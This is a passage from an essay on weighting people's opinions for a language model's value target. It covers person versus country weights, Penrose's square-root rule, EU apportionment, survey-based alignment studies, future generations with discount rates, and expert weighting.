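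The main argument against a worldwide population is that no world public exists. Peruvians and Poles live under different laws, elect different legislatures, and have mostly not heard one another's arguments. When a pollster asks both whether their government should spend more on defence, their answers are about different governments with different neighbours. The combined percentage is arithmetically correct, but it isn't the opinion of any actual public.

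This is a good reason to keep domestic questions national. It is less persuasive for carbon emissions, because letting one affected country answer alone would be harder to justify than using an imperfect sum.

Another objection is that large nations would set the defaults for small ones. India and China together have about 35% of the world's people. Iceland has about 0.005%, so a model that sampled from humanity by headcount would draw an Icelander's answer about once in 20,000 conversations. Whether this is unfair to Iceland depends on whether individuals or states should be represented, a question that Gabriel raises about votes on AI principles and leaves open.

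### Persons, countries and the exponent between them

The case for counting persons equally starts from the fact that only persons have answers to give. Gabriel notes that one person, one vote can express the value of equality. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2012), in *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations*, connect this principle to anonymity, the requirement that a collective decision depend on which votes people cast and not on who cast them. Some theorists treat anonymity as a minimum requirement for a democratic procedure.

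One argument for counting countries equally is that each is a separate attempt at living together, with its own laws, institutions and often its own language. A larger population adds people to an attempt without creating another one. On this view, weighting by person lets a few very large societies outweigh most of what humanity has learned about how to live. Equal weights also have a precedent in the UN General Assembly, which gives every member state one vote and is the closest thing the world has to an established procedure for everyone.

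A single formula covers both positions and everything between them. If country *i* has *N<sub>i</sub>* people, let its weight be

$$w_i = \frac{N_i^{\,a}}{\sum_j N_j^{\,a}}$$

With *a* = 1, weights are proportional to population, which is weighting by person. With *a* = 0, every country gets the same weight. With *a* = 1/2, weights are proportional to the square root of population. Each person in country *i* carries a weight of *w<sub>i</sub>*/*N<sub>i</sub>*, which is proportional to *N<sub>i</sub><sup>a−1</sup>*, so for any *a* below 1, a person in a small country counts for more than a person in a large one.

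Take three countries with 1,440 million, 340 million and 0.4 million people, roughly the sizes of India, the United States and Iceland. Suppose that 30%, 60% and 90% of their people support some policy (these opinions are invented):

| | By person (*a* = 1) | Square root (*a* = 1/2) | By country (*a* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the largest country | 81% | 67% | 33% |
| Weight of the middle country | 19% | 32% | 33% |
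| Weight of the smallest country | 0.02% | 1% | 33% |
| Weight of one person in the smallest country, relative to one in the largest | 1 | 60 | 3,600 |
| **Support for the policy in the target** | 36% | 40% | 60% |

How far the weights move a real target depends on how much countries actually disagree. The ratios between persons depend only on population.

Equal country weights can make one person in a small country count as much as 3,600 people in the largest, which is hard to defend to someone in the largest country. The less populous half of the UN's 193 members would supply half of the target, though it has only about 4% of the world's people. It would also be easier for an organised group to shift the target by filling a small country's sample.

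Equal weighting by country protects distinct ways of life only if they have a state, but even if the right unit is the country rather than the individual, the rule should protect them wherever they exist. Tens of millions of Kurds, who live mostly in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria, would get no weight of their own, while Iceland would get as much as India. A developer who cares about diversity could weight languages or cultural traditions instead, but someone would have to decide which ones to include.

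Changes in borders can also change the weights. When Czechoslovakia split in 1993, equal weighting of countries would have doubled its people's combined weight relative to everyone else's, and square-root weights would have raised it by about 40%. Only *a* = 1 leaves it unchanged, for the same reason that splitting a district in the city example had no effect when residents counted equally.

Weighting by headcount has a drawback if the model always gives the most common answer. In the example, once 62% of people in the largest country agree, nobody elsewhere can change the result, because 62% of 81% is already half of the total. Sampling represents small countries better. Their people supply few of the answers, but the model will still often express their views if people elsewhere share them. Only opinions that are both local and rare nearly disappear, and many of these concern domestic questions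 that a national target could handle.

### Penrose's square-root rule

There is a well-known argument for using the square root. Lionel Penrose proposed the rule in 1946 for the UN General Assembly. Machover (2007) writes in *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers* that Penrose hoped the UN would grow into a kind of federal world government. The cold war ended that hope, and social-choice researchers largely forgot the rule for decades.

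Penrose wanted every citizen to have the same chance of deciding an outcome. In his model, citizens vote yes or no within their own country, and the country's delegate casts one undivided vote for the majority's choice. A citizen decides the outcome only if their vote tips the country and the country's vote tips the assembly.

Suppose everyone votes as if by tossing a fair coin. In a country with *n* voters, where *n* is odd, one vote tips the result when the other *n* − 1 split evenly. The probability of that is

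$$\binom{n-1}{(n-1)/2}\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

If everyone in the example votes, a citizen's chance of tipping the national vote is about 1 in 800 in the smallest country and 1 in 48,000 in the largest. The largest country has 3,600 times as many people, but this chance is only 60 times smaller. For citizens of both countries to have equal influence, the largest country therefore needs 60 times the smallest country's chance of tipping the assembly, which is the square root of the ratio of their populations.

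The last step, which sets a country's weight from its chance of deciding the assembly's vote, works only approximately and only when there are many countries. Machover suggests about 15 or more. It fails badly with three countries, where square-root weights give the largest country 67%, so it wins every vote and the other two have no power.

Penrose's conclusion does not carry over to a distributional target, because a mixture has no undivided national votes. If 40% of a country disagrees with its majority, that 40% goes into the target too. When one person in country *i* switches from one answer to another, the target's probability for the new answer rises by exactly

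$$\frac{w_i}{N_i}$$

whatever anyone else says. Nobody has to wait for a tie. Equal influence therefore requires *w<sub>i</sub>*/*N<sub>i</sub>* to be the same in every country, which means *a* = 1. Square-root weights would give a person in the smallest country 60 times the influence of a person in the largest, which is the kind of inequality Penrose wanted to remove.

This agrees with how Kurz and colleagues describe real assemblies. If a country's delegates can split their votes to reflect disagreement at home, the remaining difficulty is rounding each country's share to a whole number of seats. A mixture needs no rounding, since its weights can be fractions.

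Under Penrose's assumptions, square-root weights would equalise everyone's expected influence if a developer reduced each country to its most common answer and then had the model sample from the countries by weight. A person would then affect the target only by changing their country's most common answer. But this procedure discards every national minority, and keeping minorities is the reason for using a distribution. Square-root weights are more relevant if governments send delegates to a council that votes on how a model should behave.

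Even there, the evidence is against the coin-toss model. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested it on American and European elections. The model implies that large electorates almost always split nearly 50/50. With the 154 million people who voted in the 2024 US presidential election, the standard deviation of a candidate's share would be 0.004 percentage points. Trump's 1.5-point lead over Harris, though close by ordinary standards, put him about 0.75 points above an even split, which would be about 190 standard deviations.

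Real voters share news, economies and leaders, so their votes move together. Gelman and colleagues write the chance that one vote is decisive as the probability density of a 50/50 result divided by the number of voters, *n*. In the coin-toss model, this density grows with the square root of *n*, which gives Penrose's rule. In the election data, it hardly depends on *n*, so the chance falls roughly as 1/*n*. They conclude that weights proportional to population are basically fair even when each jurisdiction casts its votes as a bloc.

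Kurz and colleagues find that, for decisions along a scale such as the size of a subsidy, fair weights depend on how far opinions divide by country. In their model, each delegate takes the position of their country's median voter, and the assembly chooses the weighted median of the delegates' positions. Square-root weights are close to fair if citizens' positions are independent, so that countries differ only by chance. If people within a country tend to agree and the main divisions are between countries, fair weights are nearly proportional to population.

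The more countries are distinct communities whose members have much in common, the more Kurz and colleagues' model supports weighting by headcount. This is a problem for anyone who offers the square root as a compromise with equal country weights, because the case for equal weights rests on countries being such communities.

At a European Union summit in June 2007, Poland argued for square-root weights in the Council of Ministers, where each member state's government has a vote, but found almost no support. Machover, who favours the rule, calculates that countries of about 11 million people, such as Greece, Portugal and Belgium, would have gained most compared with the system the summit adopted. Governments can work out in advance which countries any exponent favours, so a developer should expect the same kind of lobbying.

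### Weights that maximise satisfaction

Another possible goal, besides equal influence, is to maximize the total satisfaction of all citizens. Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, study this goal when each country sends one representative. They conclude that a country's weight should equal the expected surplus of citizens who agree with its representative's vote over those who disagree. If 62% of a country says yes and 38% says no, the surplus is 24% of its population. A divided country gets less weight than a united country of the same size, because its vote contains less information about what its people want.

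In their example, two countries have one person each and a third has three. Each person is independently equally likely to prefer either of two options, and gets +1 if their preferred option wins and −1 if it loses. If the countries' votes have weights of 1, 1 and 3, the third country always decides, and expected total satisfaction is 1.5. The best weights are 1, 1 and 1.5, which raise expected total satisfaction to 1.75. These weights amount to one vote per country because any two countries can outvote the third.

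If all five people vote directly, expected satisfaction is 1.875, higher than under either system, so this example supports equal country weights only when people vote through representatives. Barberà and Jackson describe direct democracy as the most efficient case because no information is lost between citizens and representatives. Their unequal weights compensate for that missing information, which a developer with survey answers from every country already has.

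One way to connect weights with population is to model each country as blocks of people who always agree, with different blocks independent of each other. If blocks are the same size everywhere, larger countries have more of them, and the best weights approach the square root of population. If every country has the same number of blocks, the best weights are proportional to population.

Barberà and Jackson compare both versions with two sets of weights for the EU's Council of Ministers. The weights in the Nice Treaty of 2000 were close to the square-root version. With blocks of a million people, that version explains 96% of the variation in the treaty's weights, compared with 81% for population alone. A draft EU constitution of 2003 proposed weights proportional to population. They suspect that the correct model is between the two versions, since Malta surely has more than one block but fewer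 than Germany.

Their criterion also undermines the case for a distributional target, because maximising total satisfaction question by question leads to a point target. Suppose 60% of humanity prefers one answer and 40% another, with the same payoffs of +1 and −1. Always giving the majority's answer produces an average payoff of 0.2 per person, while a model that samples the two answers in those proportions averages only 0.04. Anyone who wants a distribution must therefore value something else, such as giving each group its turn, and cannot rely on this argument to choose the weights.

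### Degressive proportionality in the European Parliament

The European Parliament allocates seats by a rule that falls between weighting persons equally and weighting countries equally. The EU's treaty, quoted in Lewik's *Composition of the European Parliament Article 14 TEU*, requires representation to be "degressively proportional", with at least 6 and at most 96 seats for each member state. Koriyama, Laslier and colleagues (2012), in *Optimal Apportionment*, quote a 2007 Parliament resolution that sets two conditions. A member from a more populous state must represent more citizens than a member from a less populous one, but a less populous state may never have more seats than a more populous one. Leaving rounding aside, making seats proportional to population raised to any exponent strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies both conditions.

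Agence Europe's *Composition of European Parliament for 2024-2029 term ratified* lists 96 of the 720 seats for Germany and 6 for Malta. Germany has about 83 million people and Malta a little over half a million, so each German member represents roughly 870,000 people and each Maltese member about 94,000. A Maltese resident thus has about nine times the representation of a German resident. Allocating seats in proportion to population raised to the power of about 0.55 would produce this ratio between the two countries. Kurz and colleagues fitted a similar exponent, 0.47, to the Council's older voting weights, but the EU has since moved the Council closer to proportionality.

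The Parliament's numbers come from political bargaining, not a formula. In 2023 the European Council, made up mainly of the member states' leaders, said the Parliament should propose an objective and lasting method by the end of 2026. So even a union with shared courts and elections has gone decades without agreeing on an exponent. Members of the Parliament can vote differently from colleagues from the same country, so Penrose's argument about undivided votes cannot justify the system.

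Koriyama and colleagues' justification does not depend on coin tosses. It assumes that people care how often collective decisions match their wishes, and that each extra success matters less the more often someone already succeeds. Suppose one large country has more than half of the people, four small ones of equal size have the rest, and the countries' preferences are independent. With proportional weights, the large country wins every time, and people who agree with a small country's majority get their way half the time, by luck. Suppose the large country's weight is then reduced until it loses only when all four others oppose it, which happens 1 time in 16. Its success rate falls from 100% to about 94%, while the small countries' rises from 50% to about 56%. If success matters much more to people who succeed less often, total satisfaction goes up, even though the small countries together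 have fewer people.

This argument applies to a mixture better than Penrose's does, but it supports raising the probability of rare answers, wherever the people who hold them live, rather than giving small countries extra weight. People in a mixture care about how often the model gives their answer. A Maltese user who shares the world's most common view already hears it often, while an Indian user with a rare view rarely hears theirs.

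How much to raise them depends on how quickly the value of success levels off. Write *s<sub>y</sub>* for the share of people who hold answer *y* and *q<sub>y</sub>* for the model's probability of giving it. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of *q<sub>y</sub>*, the total is highest when

$$q_y = s_y$$

which is weighting by person with no adjustment. The mathematics is the same as for the cross-entropy loss. Rare answers deserve a boost only if satisfaction levels off faster than the logarithm.

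One older criterion does produce weights that level off that fast. Koriyama and colleagues describe an argument by the econometrician Henri Theil, who supposed that a citizen's request is heard with probability equal to the country's weight, *w<sub>i</sub>*. A citizen then needs 1/*w<sub>i</sub>* attempts on average. Theil chose the weights that minimize the average number of attempts across all citizens, which are proportional to the square root of each country's population.

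This fits a sampling model surprisingly well, because a user really can ask again until a compatriot's answer comes up. In the three-country example, the expected number of attempts is:

| | By person | Square root | By country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen of the largest country | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Citizen of the middle country | 5.2 | 3.1 | 3 |
| Citizen of the smallest country | 4,451 | 90 | 3 |
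| **Average over all citizens** | 3 | 1.8 | 3 |

Theil's criterion is the best argument for using square-root weights in a mixture, but it assumes that users are satisfied only by a compatriot's answer. If users care about the answer and not who gave it, the criterion instead weights each answer by the square root of its share. A 90/10 split in world opinion would then become 75/25, regardless of which countries the opinions came from. That may be a reasonable way to protect minorities, but the developer should defend it openly as an adjustment to opinion, because the model would express unpopular views more often than people hold them.

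### Weights that nobody chose

Researchers have mostly avoided choosing between weighting by person and by country by comparing models with one country at a time. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known early example, GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset built at Anthropic. It contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs in many countries.

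For each question, they calculated each country's distribution of answers as the share of those answering who chose each option. They scored the model's similarity to each country as one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance (another measure of the gap between two distributions) between the model's probabilities and the country's distribution, averaged over the questions. Every country got its own score, so they didn't need weights between countries. Within countries, they used raw counts without survey weights, so any imbalance in who answered also affected the country's distribution.

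The model tested, which is now outdated, gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1%, while 41% of American, 49% of Turkish and 83% of Russian respondents chose that answer.

Asking the model to answer as someone from a particular country brought its answers closer to opinion in that country overall, but sometimes because it relied on a stereotype. When asked to answer as a Russian, it called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 74% of the time, although only about 31% of Russians did. Asking the questions in Russian did not bring its answers closest to Russian opinion either. Durmus and colleagues do not say how much representation each culture should have.

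*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), a later study, shows what can happen when nobody sets the weights. It compared countries' opinions with those of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and found the model about equally close to each of the six countries it matched best. The researchers suggest that the model had learned an "average" cross-country view, but these six countries also largely agree with one another, which would make their scores similar anyway. If the model did learn an average, each country's weight in it came from whatever text and feedback the developer used, and nobody can inspect those weights directly.

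The same thing happens in plain sight when someone pools survey data. If country *i* has *n<sub>i</sub>* respondents and the developer combines everyone's answers, the country's weight is

$$w_i = \frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}$$

Population does not appear in this formula. Pollsters choose sample sizes based on budget and the precision they need. Precision depends on the number of respondents and hardly at all on the size of the country, so a random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about 3 points in both Iceland and India. International surveys therefore often interview similar numbers of people in countries of very different sizes. Pooling the responses then comes close to weighting by country, even if no one has argued for that choice.

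Suppose the surveys in the three-country example have 3,000, 1,000 and 1,000 respondents. Pooling the respondents gives the countries weights of 60%, 20% and 20%, and support for the invented policy is 48%, which differs from the result under each of the three rules. Countries without a survey get a weight of zero.

Once someone has chosen an exponent, the developer can correct the results simply by applying survey weights, using each country's intended weight in place of its population share. Weighting by person multiplies answers from the largest country by 1.35, those from the middle country by 0.95 and those from the smallest by about 0.001. The precision of the result depends mostly on the largest country's sample, so a developer who plans to weight by person should spend more of the budget there.

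OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) shows how far a survey's participant pool can differ from one chosen by any stated weighting rule. The company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries and originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States, and the rest lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, Chile, the United Kingdom, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects and ranked four possible responses to each prompt.

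OpenAI used the rankings to look for changes to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. A language model ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned some of these disagreements into proposals, which its staff adopted, postponed or rejected in an internal review. This process revised a shared default rather than a distributional target, but it also required deciding whose answers to count.

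The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if participants were simply pooled, each American resident would count about eight times as much as under a world headcount. No exponent between 0 and 1 would give the United States its share of that pool. The survey also included India, Mexico, Japan and the United Kingdom, and even if these five had been the only countries, the formula would have given the United States at most about 22%. OpenAI acknowledges that the pool was small and that its selection criteria introduced bias. It called the survey an early experiment, and it would be unfair to infer a theory of representation from it.

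In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) later released criteria that the same participants had written and rated for 986 prompts. The full version keeps conflicting criteria. The other version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and they warn that it often reflects the dominant perspectives in the pool. To score a response with the full version, they use a form of degressive weighting, applied to criteria instead of countries. They multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so sixteen times as many raters only double its influence.

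They also tested the criteria on 297 new people from 31 countries. Both new and returning participants preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time. This slightly eases the concern that the original pool was too narrow, but the new group averaged fewer than ten people per country, too few to show whether the criteria fail in any particular one.

The English requirement is harder to correct than the surplus of Americans. A developer could give each Indian participant a larger survey weight, but this would only increase the influence of Indians who read English, and most Indians do not. To include the rest, the developer would have to translate the questions and survey people in languages they understand.

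## Counting future people

A developer could in principle survey anyone alive but cannot survey people who have not been born, who will live with the results of today's choices. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum warns that an AI system built on the values of the living may give little consideration to the interests of later generations unless its designers include those generations from the start.

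A date of birth is as morally arbitrary as a place of birth, and future people may vastly outnumber the living. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, cite a conservative estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> future people, more than 10,000 for each person alive today. They also describe how a very powerful AI might keep its initial values for a very long time. In that case, nearly everyone who lived under those values would have had no part in choosing them.

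People alive today cannot be relied on to speak up for future people. In the survey behind *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences*, participants' allocations of resources confirmed that people discount the needs of future generations. Thompson (2010), in *Representing future generations*, adds that concern for one's own children and grandchildren is too weak a safeguard when a policy's largest effects come a century later.

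The opposing view is that a public consists of its present members. Baum quotes the economist Stephen Marglin, who took it as an axiom that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of people who already belong to the political community. Thompson, who wants more protection for the future, gives a reason for this view. Democracies are less likely than other governments to sacrifice a whole generation to a distant goal, because they have to answer to actual citizens. Future people can't contradict anyone who claims to speak for them, so giving them most of the weight would give great power to whoever speaks for them.

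### Whether today's choices affect future people

Many theorists would include future people because of the all-affected principle, which gives everyone affected by a decision a say in it. Tännsjö (2007), in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, argues that the principle does not apply to future people. Major policies change whom people marry and when they have children, and a child conceived a month later is a different child. Derek Parfit, who made this problem famous, thought that after three centuries a community might contain nobody who would have been born under a different policy.

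Suppose the present generation disposes of nuclear waste carelessly, and people living near it in 300 years have poorer lives as a result. If that generation had handled the waste safely, different people would have lived there. As long as their lives are worth living, the careless policy has made none of them worse off, so Tännsjö concludes that it has not affected them in the ordinary sense. He still thinks the policy is wrong, even though it wrongs nobody in particular. In his view, voters should look for the morally correct answer instead of trying to represent people who do not exist.

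In *Democracy and Future Generations* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Iñigo González-Ricoy describes one reply, that rights can belong to future people as a type, so whoever turns out to live near the waste has a right not to be poisoned by it. This seems enough to show that future people deserve protection. Tännsjö's argument is also weakest for the next generation or two, some of whom will exist whatever a government decides.

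Even with this reply, a distributional target would depend on the choices it is meant to guide. Suppose one policy leads to ten billion people and another to eleven billion different people with different values. A model that advises on the choice cannot match the shares of values in "the future population", because there are two possible future populations. Each may also approve of the policy that brought it into existence.

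In a paper in Roussos and Bowman's *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2021), Gustaf Arrhenius imagines that every possible person is represented by a guardian angel, who votes for whatever is best for that person. Each vote counts in proportion to what the person has at stake. The result depends on whether existing can be better for someone than never existing.

Surveys cannot settle whether existing can be better than never existing. If it can, possible people have a stake in whether they exist, and their angels cast one vote for each unit of welfare they would have. Suppose the choice is between 10 billion people with a welfare of 100 each and 2 trillion people with a welfare of 1 each. The first population gets 1 trillion votes and the second gets 2 trillion, so the second wins even though its lives are barely worth living. It could also outvote the living. If existing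 cannot be better than never existing, people who would exist under only one of the policies have nothing at stake, so their angels abstain and the living mostly decide.

### Interests and values

The guardian angels vote according to people's interests, meaning what would make their lives go well, but a distributional target needs people's values, meaning the answers they would give to the model's questions. We can guess some future interests. Thompson thinks it safe to assume that people in the remote future will not want toxic chemicals, foul air or chronic disease. But we can't infer from someone's need for clean air in 2150 whether they will approve of editing an embryo's genes, let alone what percentage of their contemporaries will agree.

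A developer could protect future people's interests without including them in the reference population, for example by training a model to point out long-term harms. Including their values requires estimating what share of them would give each answer. As Baum notes, nobody can survey or observe people who do not yet exist, so someone alive must answer for them. Imagining a single spokesperson would not be enough, because future people will disagree with one another.

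Their values may also depend on the models. Suppose 40% of the next generation would support some policy if they had never used a model. A developer predicts 70% and trains a model to match, and using it moves the generation's opinion halfway toward the model's answers. Support ends up at 55%, so the prediction looks wrong by 15 points when it was really wrong by 30. In general, if *p* is the support there would have been without the model, *m* is the prediction and *c* is how far opinion moves toward it, from 0 to 1, the error that anyone can observe is

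$$m - \big[(1-c)\,p + c\,m\big] = (1-c)(m-p)$$

If *c* is 1, every prediction comes true. The problem is that a developer could count the model's own effect as evidence that the forecast was right. Influence alone is not an objection, because parents and schools have always shaped children's values too.

### How much weight the living would keep

Suppose there are 8 billion living people and a trillion future ones, and everyone counts equally. The living then hold

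$$\frac{8}{8 + 1{,}000} \approx 0.8\%$$

of the weight. If every living person changed their mind about a policy, from unanimous opposition to unanimous support, the target would move by 0.8 percentage points. The other 99.2% of the weight would rest on the developer's guess about future people. With 10<sup>14</sup> future people, the living would hold about 0.008%. The more seriously a developer takes the numbers, the less the target depends on anything that anyone has measured.

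Discounting later generations avoids this. Treat the living as one generation, assume that all generations are the same size, and let each weigh *d* times as much as the one before. If the generations never end, the living hold

$$\frac{1}{1 + d + d^2 + \dots} = 1 - d$$

of the weight. When each generation weighs half as much as the one before, the living hold 50%, their children's generation 25% and their grandchildren's 12.5%. The table gives the result for several annual discount rates, with 30 years to a generation. The last row uses a trillion future people instead of an endless future.

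| Annual discount rate | Weight relative to the previous generation | The living | Next three generations | Everyone later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.41 | 59% | 38% | 3% |
| 2.3% | 0.50 | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| 1% | 0.74 | 26% | 44% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 3% | 8% | 89% |
| None | 1 | 0.8% | 2.4% | 96.8% |

Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 1%, both ordinary-looking rates, cuts living people's share of the total weight by more than half. Choosing the rate is therefore a value judgment, and it affects the target more than most disagreements among the people surveyed do.

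The economist Kenneth Arrow defended discounting on democratic grounds, because people's preferences usually favour the present. But this lets the living decide how much everyone else counts, which is the problem that including future people is meant to fix. People's preferences also don't yield a single discount rate. Baum cites a review of 41 studies whose estimates ran from −6% to infinity. At −6%, each generation would outweigh the one before, and in an endless future the living's share of the weight would fall to zero. At an infinite rate, the living would hold all the weight.

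Some reasons for discounting are factual. If humanity has a 10% chance of dying out in each generation, the expected number of people falls by 10% each time, and the living would hold 10% of the total weight. Evidence can inform the estimate of extinction risk. A developer might also give distant generations less weight because guesses about them are so poor. That may be prudent, but poor data doesn't show that people count for less because they are born later. Barrett and Schmidt report that most philosophers reject discounting well-being only because of when it occurs.

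### Appointed trustees

One substitute for asking future people is to appoint someone to represent them. Wales has a Commissioner for Future Generations, and González-Ricoy lists Finland, Singapore and Uruguay among other places that have tried such institutions. Future people cannot choose or dismiss their representatives. González-Ricoy describes the philosopher Anja Karnein's worry that representatives may therefore use future people's name to promote their own agenda.

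Choosing the trustees is also difficult. Thompson discusses proposals to reserve seats in a legislature for them, typically two, which is an arbitrary number and too few to have much influence. In one proposal, members of environmental groups would elect the trustees, but these groups disagree among themselves and do not speak for everything future people will care about. A developer who asked a panel of trustees for their opinions would similarly get only the distribution of opinions on that panel.

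Thompson would give trustees the narrower job of protecting future citizens' ability to decide for themselves. His model is the tribune of ancient Rome, an official who stood outside ordinary politics and could veto laws to protect the common people. In one version of his principle, each generation must leave the next at least as much capacity for collective decisions as it has. If this principle were applied to a value target, trustees would keep records of how the developer chose the target and block any step that would prevent later people from changing it. They could do this without guessing future people's opinions about embryo editing.

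### Present people who speak for the future

In Future Design, a research programme that began in Japan in the early 2010s, living people imagine themselves as a future generation or negotiate on its behalf. *Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) reports the programme's first controlled experiment, run with students at Kochi University of Technology.

Groups of three took turns as successive generations. Each group had up to ten minutes to choose between two sums of money and agree on how to divide the one it chose. The first group could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. Taking the larger sum reduced both of the next group's options by 900 yen, while taking the smaller sum left them unchanged. Successive groups would therefore get 2,700 yen each if all took the smaller sum, but 3,600, 2,700, 1,800 yen and so on if all took the larger.

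In some chains of groups, one member had instructions to negotiate on behalf of the later groups, although that member's pay still came from the current group's choice. The analysis covered 180 students in 60 groups:

| | Groups | Chose the sustainable option |
|---|---|---|
| No spokesperson | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| One spokesperson for later groups | 35 | 21 (60%) |

The spokespeople also seem to have influenced the other members of their groups. Of those members whose final opinion was clear, 54% favoured the sustainable option, compared with 28% of participants in groups without a spokesperson. About 30% of the spokespeople ended up favouring the option that cost their successors money.

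These 60 decisions are weaker evidence than 60 independent ones would be, because the groups belonged to only 12 chains and each could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. Kamijo and colleagues also caution that students may have tried to please their professors, and that participants could see the "future generation" sitting in the waiting room.

Later results vary with the place and the procedure. *Future design* (2025), a review by Tatsuyoshi Saijo, a founder of the programme, reports that adding a spokesperson had no effect in Dhaka, Bangladesh, where about 30% of groups chose the sustainable option with or without one. When the researchers then had every participant choose first as a member of the next generation and afterwards as themselves, the figure rose above 80%. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (2021),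 Shahen, Kotani and Saijo tested a similar procedure on people deciding alone in 36 situations.

In an experiment in Nepal, groups chose the sustainable option 64% of the time, and 85% when they had to leave their reasons for later generations to read. The Japanese town of Yahaba used the method in its actual planning in 2015. Some residents put on festival coats and discussed the town as if they lived in 2060. In a later session on the water supply, residents proposed higher water rates, which the town adopted.

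A survey experiment in Taiwan asked a question closer to those people might ask a model. Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, randomly assigned about half of 950 adults to imagine travelling to 2050 and write down what they found. This group was 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to choose a carbon tax over no tax. They also read that they now represented future generations and that today's emissions affect the future climate, so the instructions may have hinted at the desired answer. Kuo and colleagues mention another study in which imagining the future did not increase willingness to donate to environmental organisations.

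Social pressure may explain some of the effects. The Japan Economic Foundation describes an experiment in which support for one policy reached 87.7% in groups with an imaginary future generation, but participants who disagreed may have given in to the rest of their group.

None of these experiments tested whether participants could predict future people's values. In the money game, everyone already knew that the later groups would want more money, and the hard part was giving it to them. Saijo explains that Future Design is meant to change how people evaluate their choices, whereas conventional economic design takes their preferences as given. Future Design may be a good way to make living people less selfish, but it fails as a measurement of future opinion, because the "future" answer in Dhaka would have been 30% or over 80% depending on the instructions.

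### Trends and re-measurement

A developer could instead extend trends in opinion. Suppose support for a policy has risen from 30% to 60% in 20 years. A straight line puts it at 90% in another 20 years and above 100% about seven years after that. A curve that multiplies the odds of support by the same factor each year gives 84% after 20 years and never reaches 100%. Both fit the past equally well, and neither allows for a reversal.

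For the next decade or so, the opinions of today's young adults might improve the forecast of future opinion, and a developer could test this method on old surveys. The method cannot work for questions nobody has asked yet. A developer would also have to follow trends it dislikes, because counting future people only when opinion is moving in a welcome direction would substitute the developer's values for theirs.

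A developer can avoid forecasting by defining the reference population as everyone alive on the date of the survey, then repeating the survey and retraining the model every few years. People not yet born get no weight now, but they get the same weight as their contemporaries once they are old enough to answer. Over ten years, roughly a fifth of the world's adults would be new. If the total variation distance between their distribution and that of the other adults were 0.3, including them would move the target by about 6 points. Since developers replace their models much more often than once a decade, the main extra cost is the survey.

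This is Marglin's view applied again at each date, and it suits a distributional target better than any of the forecasts because every share comes from people who gave an answer. It also fits a reply that Barrett and Schmidt attribute to the political theorist Ludvig Beckman, that because future people can repeal the laws of present governments, those governments do not rule over them. Future people can likewise change a model's values as long as somebody can retrain the model, which is a good reason to give trustees the job of keeping retraining possible.

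Measuring opinions again does not remove the influence of earlier models. In the example where a mistaken forecast raised support from 40% to 55%, the developer would measure 55% in the next survey and train the new model to match. If the next generation started from its parents' opinions, support would stay at 55%, and the mistake would become permanent without anyone noticing. Comparing people who use the model with similar people who do not could reveal the effect, but only while there are enough non-users.

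Asking people later also cannot undo a leak of nuclear waste or bring back an extinct species. When a decision risks harm like this, future people need protection before they can give their views. Their interests in safety and in making their own choices are clear enough to justify limits on what a model recommends, regardless of what share of living people, or of an imagined future public, would approve.

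## Giving experts more weight

Any large reference population includes people who are wrong about facts, and a model with a distributional target repeats their mistakes as often as people make them. Suppose 40% of a public wants to ban genetically modified food (the figures are invented). Of the whole public, 30% want the ban because they falsely believe that eating the food would alter their genes. The other 10% know the biology and object to companies owning patents on seeds. A model with this target recommends a ban in 40 conversations out of 100, and 30 of those recommendations rest on an error.

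Elections have some protection against common mistakes. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, while a model that samples one voter's answer is right only 60% of the time. Real voters share many of their errors, so the theorem overstates how reliable elections are, but sampling one answer gets no benefit from combining votes. A developer who wants a distribution therefore needs some other protection.

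People can make moral mistakes too. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences is as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one. A model trained on world opinion in 1700 would often have defended slavery. Many of the most learned people of the time would have defended it as well, so the record is a better reason to distrust common opinion than to trust experts.

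### Mill and Brennan on competence

John Stuart Mill made the classic proposal for unequal weights in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He wanted nearly every adult to have a vote and the better educated to have several. When two people with a joint interest disagree, one has to give way, and Mill thought it more unjust for that to be the person with better judgment. Econlib quotes Mill's scale, which gives one vote to an unskilled labourer, two to a skilled one, and more to people in occupations that require more learning.

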